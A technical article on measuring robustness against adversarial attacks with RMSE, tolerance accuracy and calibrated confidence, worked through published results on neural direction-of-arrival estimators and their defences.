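# Measuring robustness under adversarial attack with RMSE, accuracy and confidence together

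## Attacked models and the three measurements

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving good answers when somebody tampers with its inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the model's output worse. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites 2004 work on spam filters and dates an effective method of attacking neural networks to 2013, when two research groups discovered it independently. Researchers have since caused errors in road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and in face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames.

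Testing a model by attacking it requires a way to measure the damage. If the model outputs a quantity, such as the direction of a radio transmitter in degrees, the obvious measure is the typical size of its error. If it picks a label, the obvious measure is the share of labels it gets right. Many models also attach a probability to their output, so the tester can check whether that probability is still reliable under attack. Taking these measurements together takes little extra work, and they can indicate very different amounts of damage.

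### How an attack works

Let $x$ be a clean input, $y$ its true answer and $f$ the model. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ wrong, subject to

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure that change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\varepsilon$. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, for instance, Croce and Hein (2020) attack small photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, which is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The budget is part of any result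 because, with $\varepsilon$ large enough, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and answering "dog" would not be a mistake.

It also matters how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the output, which may be a full list of confidence scores or just the final label. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. White-box access is a very strong assumption, but it lets a tester examine the worst case. An attacker without it can also train a substitute model, attack that model with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the real target.

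The most popular white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Training pushes the loss down by changing the model's parameters $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and pushes the loss up by changing the input, one small step at a time:

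$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, which direction raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. Then the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the set of inputs within the budget, written $x+\mathcal S$. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.030 and the step size is 0.010. Three steps upward bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, so the projection puts it back at 0.530, while other pixels may keep moving.

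PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attackers would not do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which chooses the parameters that minimise the loss the attacker maximises, $\min_\theta \mathbb E\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$.

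The attacker chooses the loss, and that choice affects how robust a model appears. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD against 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and compared losses by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the budget. The average was 54.84% with cross-entropy. It was more than four points lower with two other losses, at 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, and 50.47% with a loss Croce and Hein designed.

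In an extreme case from the same paper, one model's raw scores were so far apart that the probability of the true class came out as almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy was then zero for nearly every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein divided all the raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers. This made PGD effective again and showed that the earlier robustness figure was too high.

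An attack primarily tests how far the attacker can raise the chosen loss. A tester who maximises cross-entropy on a direction finder learns how far the probability of the true direction can fall. Finding how far the estimated angle can shift, or how high the confidence in a wrong answer can go, requires a separate optimisation for each.

### RMSE and accuracy

For a model that outputs numbers, write $\hat y_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ predictions and $y_i$ for the truth. The root mean squared error is

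$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat y_i - y_i\right)^2}.$$

RMSE has the same unit as the prediction, which makes it easy to read. Large errors dominate RMSE because it squares each error, so a single error of 30° adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 3°.

Tolerance accuracy instead counts the predictions that are close enough:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\zeta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left(|\hat y_i - y_i| \le \zeta\right),$$

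where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *T-ADD*, a paper on defending models that estimate the direction of a radio signal, use this measure because real directions are continuous and rarely fall on the grid of angles that the model knows. They set $\zeta$ to 2°. Under that rule an error of 2.1° and an error of 90° count the same.

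A classifier needs no tolerance, since a label is right or wrong. Its robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\left(f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right).$$

The minimum means that an input counts as correct only if no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run a limited set of attacks instead. Any published robust accuracy based on attacks is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, and ran it on over 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

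*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then used AutoAttack as the basis of a public leaderboard, for which it evaluated more than 120 image classifiers. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), this leaderboard is still the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* adds the accuracy of ordinary, undefended models on clean images, and finds that even the most recent robust models remain substantially behind them, above all on harder datasets. A ranking by robust accuracy alone does not show this gap.

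In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) object instead that such benchmarks use accuracy as their only metric and so reveal little about why a defence holds or fails. Their own framework has 23 metrics. The meaning of "accuracy" needs checking every time, because their formula for "adversarial accuracy" under white-box attack counts the inputs the model gets wrong, while their definition for black-box attack counts the ones it gets right.

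### Confidence and calibration

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$, also called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k p_k .$$

The constant $T>0$ is the temperature, and $T=1$ gives the ordinary softmax. Take three classes with raw scores 2, 1 and 0:

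| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

The answer is class 1 in every row, while the confidence ranges from 42% to 98%. Dividing the scores by a positive number never changes their order, so accuracy on a fixed set of inputs does not depend on $T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature is the only linear rescaling of the scores with this property, and that raising it always increases a classifier's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. Anyone can therefore change how confident a classifier looks without changing its accuracy.

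A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the model is right. That match is calibration. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a well-calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should get 80 of them right. To measure the mismatch they sort the predictions into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

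$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a group and $\mathrm{conf}$ its average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into two groups. In the first are 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 48 are right, or 80%. In the second are 40 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 28 are right, or 70%. Then

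$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6\times|0.80-0.95| + 0.4\times|0.70-0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 .$$

The problem would look smaller without the grouping. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 83% and accuracy is 76%, a gap of only 7 points, because underconfidence in the second group partly cancels the overconfidence in the first.

Accuracy and calibration can change independently even without an attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network. They then fitted a single temperature on held-out data, which is called temperature scaling, and the ECE fell to 1.26% without changing any of the network's answers. While training a network of this type, they also saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% as its negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct class, got worse. *Revisiting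 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats the general level of confidence as a nuisance that can hide real differences in calibration between models and that temperature scaling removes.

For temperature scaling, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the data used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the data the model later receives, and an attacker has every reason to break that assumption. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model is accurate. A program that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, with 10% confidence in each guess, has an expected ECE of about zero but is useless. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty answers wrong at 95% confidence. For attacked inputs it therefore makes sense to look at the wrong answers separately, as Guo, Bao and colleagues do when they average the confidence in the wrong class over all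 successful attacks. The harm often comes from confident errors, meaning wrong answers with confidence above a stated threshold.

### Ten bearings

To compare the measurements, suppose two models each estimate the bearings (compass directions) of ten transmitters, and a bearing counts as right if it is within 2° of the truth. Model A is off by 3° every time, while Model B is exact nine times and off by 30° once. Both assign 95% confidence to every bearing.

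| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 3.0° | 3.0° |
| RMSE | 3.0° | 9.5° |
| Tolerance accuracy (2°) | 0% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 95% | 5% |

Model A is about three times better than model B by RMSE, but by tolerance accuracy A is useless and B is good. Both models have the same average error, so the difference in RMSE comes entirely from squaring the errors, and the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the 2° tolerance. With a 4° tolerance, A would score 100%.

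Which model is better for steering an antenna depends on the width of the beam. If the beam reaches 2° to either side, B is better, because it hits the transmitter nine times out of ten while A misses every time. If the beam reaches 5° to either side, A is better, because it never misses.

Now suppose a ship uses the bearings to avoid a collision. At a distance of 1 km, an error of 3° misplaces the other vessel by about 52 m, and an error of 30° misplaces it by about 518 m. A safety margin of 100 m covers all of A's errors but not B's one bad bearing, so A seems clearly the better choice here, despite its accuracy of 0%.

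The confidence scores do not help with either job. A's 95% is clearly wrong by the 2° standard. B's looks well calibrated, with an ECE of 5%, but B gives the same 95% to the nine exact bearings and to the one that is off by 30°, so nobody on the ship could tell which one to distrust.

The errors so far arose without an attacker, and an attacker makes the averages even harder to interpret. Without one, a tester might read B's single failure as a rate of roughly one bearing in ten. But an attacker who finds out which input causes the failure can produce that input at the moment of closest approach, and the rate no longer means much. The attacker's goal also affects which metric changes most. Someone who wants to ruin tolerance accuracy can stop as soon as each error passes 2°, and the damage will look mild in a report that gives only the RMSE. Someone who maximises squared error gains from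 every further degree, and may do so on a few inputs that barely lower the accuracy.

The same split appears in Zheng and colleagues' simulations of radio direction finding. The question throughout is what each of these numbers leaves out when an attacker chooses the inputs.

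## Direction finding with radio signals: three metrics that disagree

A radio direction finder uses several antennas to estimate the angle from which a signal arrives. Radar and autonomous vehicles depend on this task, called direction-of-arrival (DOA) estimation. A wave that comes in at an angle reaches some antennas slightly earlier than others. If the antennas stand in a row, half a wavelength apart, the phase of the signal changes by $180^\circ \times \sin\theta$ from one antenna to the next, where $\theta$ is the angle from straight ahead. The phase changes by 90° per antenna for a signal from 30°, and by 98° for a signal from 33°. Because neighbouring directions produce such similar data, a small change to the data should be enough to make one look like the other.

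The receiver samples all its antennas at the same moment, many times over, and each set of simultaneous samples is a snapshot. Averaging the products of every pair of antenna readings over $K$ snapshots gives the covariance matrix,

$$\hat{\mathbf R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\mathbf x(n)\,\mathbf x(n)^{\mathrm H},$$

where $\mathbf x(n)$ lists the antenna readings in snapshot $n$ and $\mathrm H$ denotes the conjugate transpose. For eight antennas this is an 8 × 8 table of complex numbers, which contains the phase differences between the antennas with much of the noise averaged out.

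Papageorgiou, Sellathurai and Eldar (2020), in *Deep Networks for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation in Low SNR*, trained a convolutional network to turn this matrix into directions. The three layers of its input are the real parts of the matrix, the imaginary parts and the phases. It outputs one probability for each whole degree on a grid, so estimating an angle becomes a classification problem. Their main metric was RMSE, which can be misleading on its own even without an attacker. In one comparison, a classical method called R-MUSIC had an RMSE of 11.17°, while the network had 0.54°. Yet they describe R-MUSIC's performance there as good overall, because most of its RMSE came from a few very large errors near the ends of the angular range.

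Zheng and colleagues attack a network of this design with eight antennas and, for a single source, 181 possible directions from −90° to 90°. They report RMSE, accuracy with a 2° tolerance, and confidence for the undefended network and for four defences. In the same experiment, a defence can look successful on one of these metrics and unsuccessful on another.

### The attacks and the defences

One of the two attacks is PGD, which takes small steps along the sign of the current gradient. The other is the momentum iterative method (MIM), which keeps a running total of past gradients:

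$$g_{i+1} = \omega\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \psi\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{i+1}).$$

Here $\psi$ is the step size and $\omega$ sets how much of the old total to keep. Zheng and colleagues use $\omega = 1$, which keeps all of it. Suppose the normalised gradient for one entry of the input is 0.3, then −0.1, then 0.3. PGD moves the entry up, down and up, so it ends one step above where it started. MIM's running total is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.5, so MIM moves the entry up all three times.

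In the tests, both attacks take ten steps of 0.02 with a budget of 0.2, and the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the clean input. According to the equations, the attacker changes the network's input, the covariance matrix, rather than the radio wave. That gives the attacker more freedom than a hostile transmitter would have, because the phase layer follows from the real and imaginary layers, and an attacker who changes all three separately can create an input that no combination of radio signals would produce.

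Adversarial training (AT) is the defence that retrains the network on attacked inputs. Randomized smoothing (RS) keeps the network and runs it on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise. The most frequent answer wins, which *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes as

$$g(x) \approx \arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[f(x+\eta_k)=c\right], \qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

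A small adversarial change should matter less if every copy already contains random changes of similar size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a robustness guarantee for this procedure under the $\ell_2$ norm, where the noise level $\sigma$ controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it can also hold for a wrong answer.

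Robust feature inference (RFI) changes only the last layer of a trained network, which computes the score of class $c$ as $\beta_c^\top\phi(x)$ from a list of features $\phi(x)$. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, start from the covariance of these features over the training data. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of that covariance is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along it. They score each direction by

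$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\left(\beta_c^\top u_i\right)^2,$$

which is high if the features vary a lot along $u_i$ and class $c$ depends strongly on it. They keep the $K$ highest-scoring directions for every class and remove the rest from the weights. An attacker then gains nothing by pushing the features along a direction that the last layer no longer uses.

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, T-ADD, places a small transformer $\mathcal T$ in front of the network. It takes an input that may be under attack and outputs a cleaned version. They train it on pairs of clean inputs $x$ and attacked inputs $x_{adv}$ with the loss

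$$0.25\,\|\mathcal T(x)-x\|_1 + \|\mathcal T(x_{adv})-x\|_1 .$$

The term weighted 0.25 penalises damage to clean inputs, and the other penalises any remaining perturbation. The training examples come only from PGD, with five steps instead of ten, so MIM is an attack the cleaner was not trained on.

Confidence does not mean the same thing for all of these systems. For one source, Zheng and colleagues use the largest softmax output. For two sources the network applies a sigmoid to each raw score, which gives every angle its own probability between 0 and 1, and the confidence is the mean of the two largest. For RS with one source they use the vote share:

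$$\mathrm{Conf}_1=\max_k p_k, \qquad \mathrm{Conf}_2=\tfrac12\left(p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Conf}_{\mathrm{RS}}=\frac{G}{G_{\mathrm{sum}}},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest sigmoid outputs and $G$ is the number of the $G_{\mathrm{sum}}$ noisy copies that gave the most frequent answer. Imagine that the network gives 14° a probability of 40% on every copy and 15° a probability of 35%. The softmax confidence is 40%, but all copies vote for 14°, so the vote share is 100%. It measures how steady the answer is under random noise. An adversarial perturbation that moves the input well inside the region of a wrong angle will produce a very steady wrong answer. In the standard procedure RS can abstain if the votes are too close to support a statistical guarantee, but abstaining would not help against a wrong answer on which nearly all copies agree.

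### Better accuracy with larger errors, and the reverse

The three metrics disagree most clearly in a test with one source between −45° and 45° and noise 6 dB below the signal. Zheng and colleagues trained all systems on signals that used BPSK, a simple way of encoding data in a radio wave, and tested them on other encodings, including 16QAM and OFDM. The test has seven samples for each of 91 whole-degree angles, or 637 inputs, so an accuracy of 3.30%, for example, means 21 correct answers.

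| Signal, attack and defence | RMSE without and with the defence | Accuracy without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 16QAM, PGD, RFI | 5.95° → 13.89° | 3.30% → 68.60% |
| 16QAM, MIM, AT | 6.27° → 4.10° | 1.73% → 1.26% |
| OFDM, PGD, AT | 5.01° → 3.48° | 5.81% → 0.94% |

RFI raises the number of correct directions from 21 to 437 but more than doubles the RMSE. It would therefore look like an improvement in a report that gave only accuracy, but not in one that gave only RMSE. AT has the opposite effect on the OFDM signals, where it reduces the RMSE by almost a third but lowers the number of correct directions from 37 to 6.

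The metrics also disagree in other rows. On two related signal types, 64QAM and 256QAM, RFI's accuracy under PGD is again above 68%, but its RMSEs are 13.20° and 12.48°, compared with 6.14° and 6.30° for the undefended network. On 64QAM under MIM, AT and the undefended network have the same accuracy, 1.26%, but AT's RMSE is 4.04° and the undefended network's is 6.09°.

### What the two numbers reveal together

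RMSE and tolerance accuracy come from the same list of errors, so they can't disagree without limit. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $\zeta$ the tolerance and $R$ the largest possible error. Call an estimate within the tolerance a hit and any other a miss. The mean squared error is then a weighted average over the two groups:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = A\,h^2 + (1-A)\,m^2,$$

where $h$ is the root mean square (RMS) error of the hits and $m$ that of the misses. A hit is off by between 0 and $\zeta$, a miss by between $\zeta$ and $R$. Putting in the smallest possible values and then the largest gives

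$$(1-A)\,\zeta^2 \ \le\ \mathrm{RMSE}^2 \ \le\ A\,\zeta^2+(1-A)\,R^2 .$$

In this experiment $\zeta$ is 2°. The true angles reach 45° to either side and the network can answer up to 90°, so $R$ is 135°. For RFI's accuracy of 68.60%, the bounds are

$$\sqrt{0.314\times 2^2}\approx 1.1^\circ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{0.686\times 2^2+0.314\times 135^2}\approx 75.7^\circ .$$

An accuracy of nearly 69% is therefore compatible with an RMSE of 1.1° and with one of 75.7°. Likewise, the undefended network's RMSE of 5.95° is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 99.8%. The left-hand bound is informative only if the RMSE is smaller than the tolerance, in which case it guarantees $A \ge 1-\mathrm{RMSE}^2/\zeta^2$. T-ADD's RMSE of 0.69° under MIM guarantees an accuracy of at least 88%, and the measured value is 99.22%.

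Neither metric pins down the other, but the pair determines the size of the misses quite closely. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m^2=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2-A\,h^2}{1-A},$$

and since $h$ can only lie between 0° and 2°, it makes little difference here. RFI's misses under PGD come out at about 25° (RMS), against about 6° for the undefended network. So RFI repairs two thirds of the directions and leaves much larger errors in the remaining third. For a receiver that combines bearings from several places to locate a transmitter, it may well be the worse system, unless something else can identify the bad bearings.

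The attack is not the main source of RFI's large errors. On clean signals of the same four types, RFI has an accuracy of about 94% and an RMSE of 17° to 18°, so its few misses have an RMS error of more than 70°. On the 16QAM signals, PGD lowers the accuracy by about 26 points but also lowers the RMSE. Anyone who tracked RMSE alone would conclude that the attack had improved the system. A plausible explanation for the large errors on clean signals is that removing directions from the last layer damages predictions at a few angles. On clean 16QAM signals, RFI misses 35 of the 637 inputs, which is what would happen if it failed on all seven samples of five angles. Zheng and colleagues don't give errors by angle, so this is a guess.

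AT's misses are very different, with an RMS of about 4.1° for 16QAM under MIM and 3.5° for OFDM under PGD. The test angles and the network's answers are whole degrees, which fits the reported RMSE of 0.04° on clean signals. One error of 1° among 637 estimates would produce that value. With a tolerance of 2°, the smallest possible miss is therefore 3°, and an RMS of 3.5° means that over half of AT's misses on the OFDM signals must be exactly 3°. A tolerance of 3° would raise its accuracy from 0.94% to above 50%.

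The attack helps explain why so many errors are small. If the attacker maximises the usual classification loss, the attack tries to lower the probability of the true angle, and that probability is easiest to move to neighbouring angles. Shifts of a few degrees are enough to sharply lower accuracy at a 2° tolerance. The attack would then raise the RMSE in this experiment only as a side effect, and one that targeted the angular error directly could raise it much further.

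### Confidence in wrong directions

Under MIM the 16QAM signals give the following results, in which the difference is average confidence minus accuracy:

| System | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Average confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.88% | 1.73% | +96.15 | at least 97.8% |
| AT | 59.71% | 1.26% | +58.45 | at least 59.2% |
| RS | 94.30% | 0.63% | +93.67 | at least 94.3% |
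| RFI | 93.51% | 4.40% | +89.11 | at least 93.2% |
| T-ADD | 99.03% | 99.22% | −0.19 | no lower limit |

The last column follows from the others. If $A$ is the accuracy and $C$ is the average confidence, the average confidence in wrong answers must be at least $(C-A)/(1-A)$, even if every right answer has 100% confidence. This bound is close to $C$ when nearly all answers are wrong. The undefended network is wrong on 626 of 637 inputs, with almost full confidence on most of them. RS is wrong on 633, and the noisy copies agree on those wrong answers about 94% of the time.

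Confidence minus accuracy is easy to compute because it needs only two averages. ECE can never be smaller than the size of this overall difference, because gaps in separate confidence groups can't cancel out in ECE. A difference of 94 points is therefore enough to show poor calibration without any grouping, but a difference near zero is much weaker evidence of good calibration. For example, T-ADD has only five wrong answers in this test, so its average confidence would hardly change if it gave 99% confidence to all five.

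Other results suggest that T-ADD's confidence does not follow its accuracy closely. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of snapshots, with noise slightly stronger than the signal. Under MIM, T-ADD's accuracy rose from 73.67% with 128 snapshots to 85.56% with 2,048, while they describe its confidence as relatively unchanged. If so, the difference between confidence and accuracy must have moved by roughly twelve points, and the near-perfect match on the 16QAM signals was partly due to favourable conditions. This is plausible because the network calculates its confidence from the cleaned input. If the transformer turns an attacked signal into a convincing clean signal from the wrong direction, nothing in that input would lower the network's confidence.

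There is also a mismatch between the event that counts as correct and the event to which the confidence refers. Accuracy accepts any estimate within 2° of the truth, but the largest softmax output is the probability of a single grid angle. A network that divides its probability evenly between 14° and 15° has a confidence of 50%, although it may be sure that the source lies in that region. For an answer $\hat\theta$ the matching quantity would be

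$$\mathrm{Conf}_{\zeta} = \sum_{j:\,|\theta_j-\hat\theta|\le\zeta} p_j ,$$

the total probability of the grid angles $\theta_j$ within the tolerance. It is never smaller than the largest output, so for the systems with a softmax the true overconfidence under MIM could be worse than the table shows. AT would probably change most. Under PGD it has an accuracy of 83.52% and a confidence of only 74.88%, which looks like underconfidence, but may only mean that its probability spreads over several neighbouring angles. On clean 16QAM signals it makes no errors at all and still has an average confidence of 75.83%.

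The attack does not alter the trained network, so the decision boundaries stay where they are. Zheng and colleagues therefore can't be literally right when they suggest that the undefended network stays confident because the perturbations distort those boundaries. Instead, the attack moves the input across a boundary and, if steps remain, keeps moving it in whatever direction raises the loss. Each further step that lowers the probability of the true angle can raise the network's confidence in a false one.

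### High confidence as a merit

Zheng and colleagues interpret RS's confidence in two incompatible ways. When they vary the noise, they criticise RS for high confidence in incorrect predictions. When they vary the strength of the attack, they note that RS's confidence barely changes and call this a likely sign of insufficient robustness. But for a sparse array, in which the eight antennas are unevenly spaced, they write that "only RS and T-ADD maintain high confidence scores" and treat this as further evidence that their approach is robust.

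The results for one source on the sparse array do not support grouping RS with T-ADD. RS has a confidence of 89.78%, an accuracy of 0% and an RMSE of 10.14° under PGD, and 88.79%, 0% and 11.40° under MIM. The undefended network has a lower RMSE than RS under both attacks. Under PGD, T-ADD has a confidence of 91.83% and an accuracy of 90.67%, so its confidence is justified on average. RS is about as confident as T-ADD, and only the accuracy shows that its confidence is unjustified.

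AT's accuracy under PGD is also 0%, with a confidence of 27.93%. On clean signals from the same array it gets every direction right, but its average confidence is even lower, at 24.43%. A user who rejects every bearing below 50% would be safe from the attack but would also reject the correct bearings, and no other threshold would separate attacked signals from clean ones. AT's confidence may be low partly because the test angles here lie halfway between grid points, so two equally good answers share the probability.

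With two sources on the sparse array, accuracy under PGD is 80.00% for the undefended network, 3.42% for AT, and 0% for both RS and RFI. AT and RS also fail on clean signals, where their accuracy is only 3.24% and 5.23%, compared with 99.46% for the undefended network. Their low accuracy under PGD is therefore not evidence that the attack is especially effective against them. Results for attacked inputs alone would not show that AT and RS fail without an attack, whichever of the three metrics were used.

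### Which model the attacks targeted

All these comparisons depend on each system having faced an attack designed to defeat it. A white-box attacker would follow the gradient of $L(f(\mathcal T(x)),y)$ against T-ADD, which passes through both the transformer and the network, and would average gradients over many noisy copies of the input against RS. The attack equations in the paper contain only $L(f(x),y)$, where $f$ is the direction-finding network. Zheng and colleagues do give the worst case over $f(\mathcal T(x+\delta))$ as the goal of the defence, but they replace it with the reconstruction loss because they consider it intractable. They never state that the attacks in their tests were computed through any of the defences.

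Several results suggest that they did not. The comparison includes ESPRIT, a classical algorithm that finds directions from the structure of the antenna signals and has no trained parameters. The paper attributes ESPRIT's high RMSE to white-box attacks. The attacks it describes need a network's loss gradient, so the examples given to ESPRIT were most likely generated using the direction-finding network. The defended systems may well have received the same examples.

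RFI's large gain in accuracy is also suspicious. Singh and colleagues tested RFI on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under PGD from 1.02% to 4.35% when the attack targeted the network with RFI in place, and to 10.36% when the examples were made using the network without RFI. RFI therefore looked about three times as effective in the second case. In the direction-finding test, RFI raised accuracy by 65 points. Radio data differ from photographs, and the comparison can't prove anything, but a gain that large is hard to reconcile with an attack on the complete system.

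The difference between the two attacks also suggests that the adversarial examples were generated on the undefended network. PGD and MIM have the same budget and number of steps, and both nearly destroy the undefended network's accuracy on the 16QAM signals, reducing it to 3.30% and 1.73%. With a defence in place, MIM lowers accuracy far more than PGD does. AT's accuracy is 83.52% under PGD and 1.26% under MIM, RS's goes from 72.68% to 0.63%, and RFI's from 68.60% to 4.40%. If each attack had targeted the defended system, it would be surprising for PGD to cause so many fewer errors than a similar attack. It is less surprising if the examples came from the undefended network, because PGD's perturbations may fit that network too closely to work on another. AT may instead have learned to resist PGD in particular.

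Testing a defence with examples made against the undefended model is called oblivious evaluation, and it tends to make the defence look stronger than it is. If T-ADD was tested this way, its 99.22% is its accuracy against an attacker who does not know that the transformer exists. The transformer's convolutions and attention layers have usable gradients, so an attacker who does know about it could make examples against the defended system itself. Zheng and colleagues plan to study attacks that transfer from one model to another in future work, although their tests of the defended systems may already have used such attacks.

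In the 16QAM test, T-ADD has the lowest RMSE, the highest accuracy and the best match between confidence and accuracy. But all three metrics are computed on the same attacked inputs, so their agreement doesn't rule out a weak attack. If the attack is too weak, all three will overstate T-ADD's robustness.

### A statistical test behind the network

A different approach is to check the network's estimate with a method that does not depend on learned features. Wang and Sahay (2025), in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, pair a network with a generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT). A test of this type compares two hypotheses about the data $\mathbf Z$, here that a signal of interest is present ($H_1$) or absent ($H_0$). It fits the unknown quantities as well as possible under each and takes the ratio of the resulting likelihoods:

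$$\Lambda=\frac{\max_{\Sigma,\,a}\ p(\mathbf Z\mid H_1,\Sigma,a)}{\max_{\Sigma}\ p(\mathbf Z\mid H_0,\Sigma)} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance and $a$ contains the signal amplitudes. A large ratio means the data are much easier to explain with a signal than without one.

To find the direction, the receiver computes one covariance matrix, $\hat{\mathbf R}_{old}$, from the snapshots just before the signal starts and another, $\hat{\mathbf R}_{new}$, from the snapshots just after. It then forms $(\hat{\mathbf R}_{old}+\beta\mathbf I)^{-1}\hat{\mathbf R}_{new}$, where the small constant $\beta$ keeps the inverse stable. This product emphasises whatever is new in the later snapshots. Its dominant eigenvector describes the new signal's pattern across the antennas, and the receiver picks the angle whose theoretical pattern best matches it.

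The network estimates the direction faster than the test does, so the receiver starts decoding the signal with the network's estimate while the test is still running. If the two directions differ, the receiver starts again with the test's direction. Because the final direction always comes from the test, an attacker who fools the network every time can force the receiver to repeat its work, but can't change the final direction without also defeating the test.

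Wang and Sahay base their confidence in the test on a bound. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the received data, the covariance changes by

$$(\mathbf Z+\delta)(\mathbf Z+\delta)^{\mathrm H}-\mathbf Z\mathbf Z^{\mathrm H} = \mathbf Z\delta^{\mathrm H}+\delta\mathbf Z^{\mathrm H}+\delta\delta^{\mathrm H}$$

before any averaging. The terms with one $\delta$ grow in proportion to the budget $\varepsilon$ and the last grows with its square, so the total change is at most $C_1\varepsilon+C_2\varepsilon^2$ for some constants. A small perturbation changes the covariance only slightly, and with a stable inverse it changes the test only slightly. The network in their direction-finding task also starts from covariance matrices, but nothing limits how strongly its layers amplify a small change.

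Accuracy is the only metric available for direction finding. The network chooses among 61 directions in steps of 2°. In an earlier version of the paper, the network's accuracy fell rapidly once a single-step gradient attack exceeded about a hundredth of the signal's power, while the test's accuracy stayed above 70% throughout. Up to 30% of the test's directions were therefore wrong, but accuracy doesn't measure whether they were one step away, like most of AT's misses, or far off, like RFI's. There is no confidence score either, although agreement between the network and the test could serve as one. An attacker can't raise this agreement by manipulating the network alone, which would give it an advantage over a softmax output.

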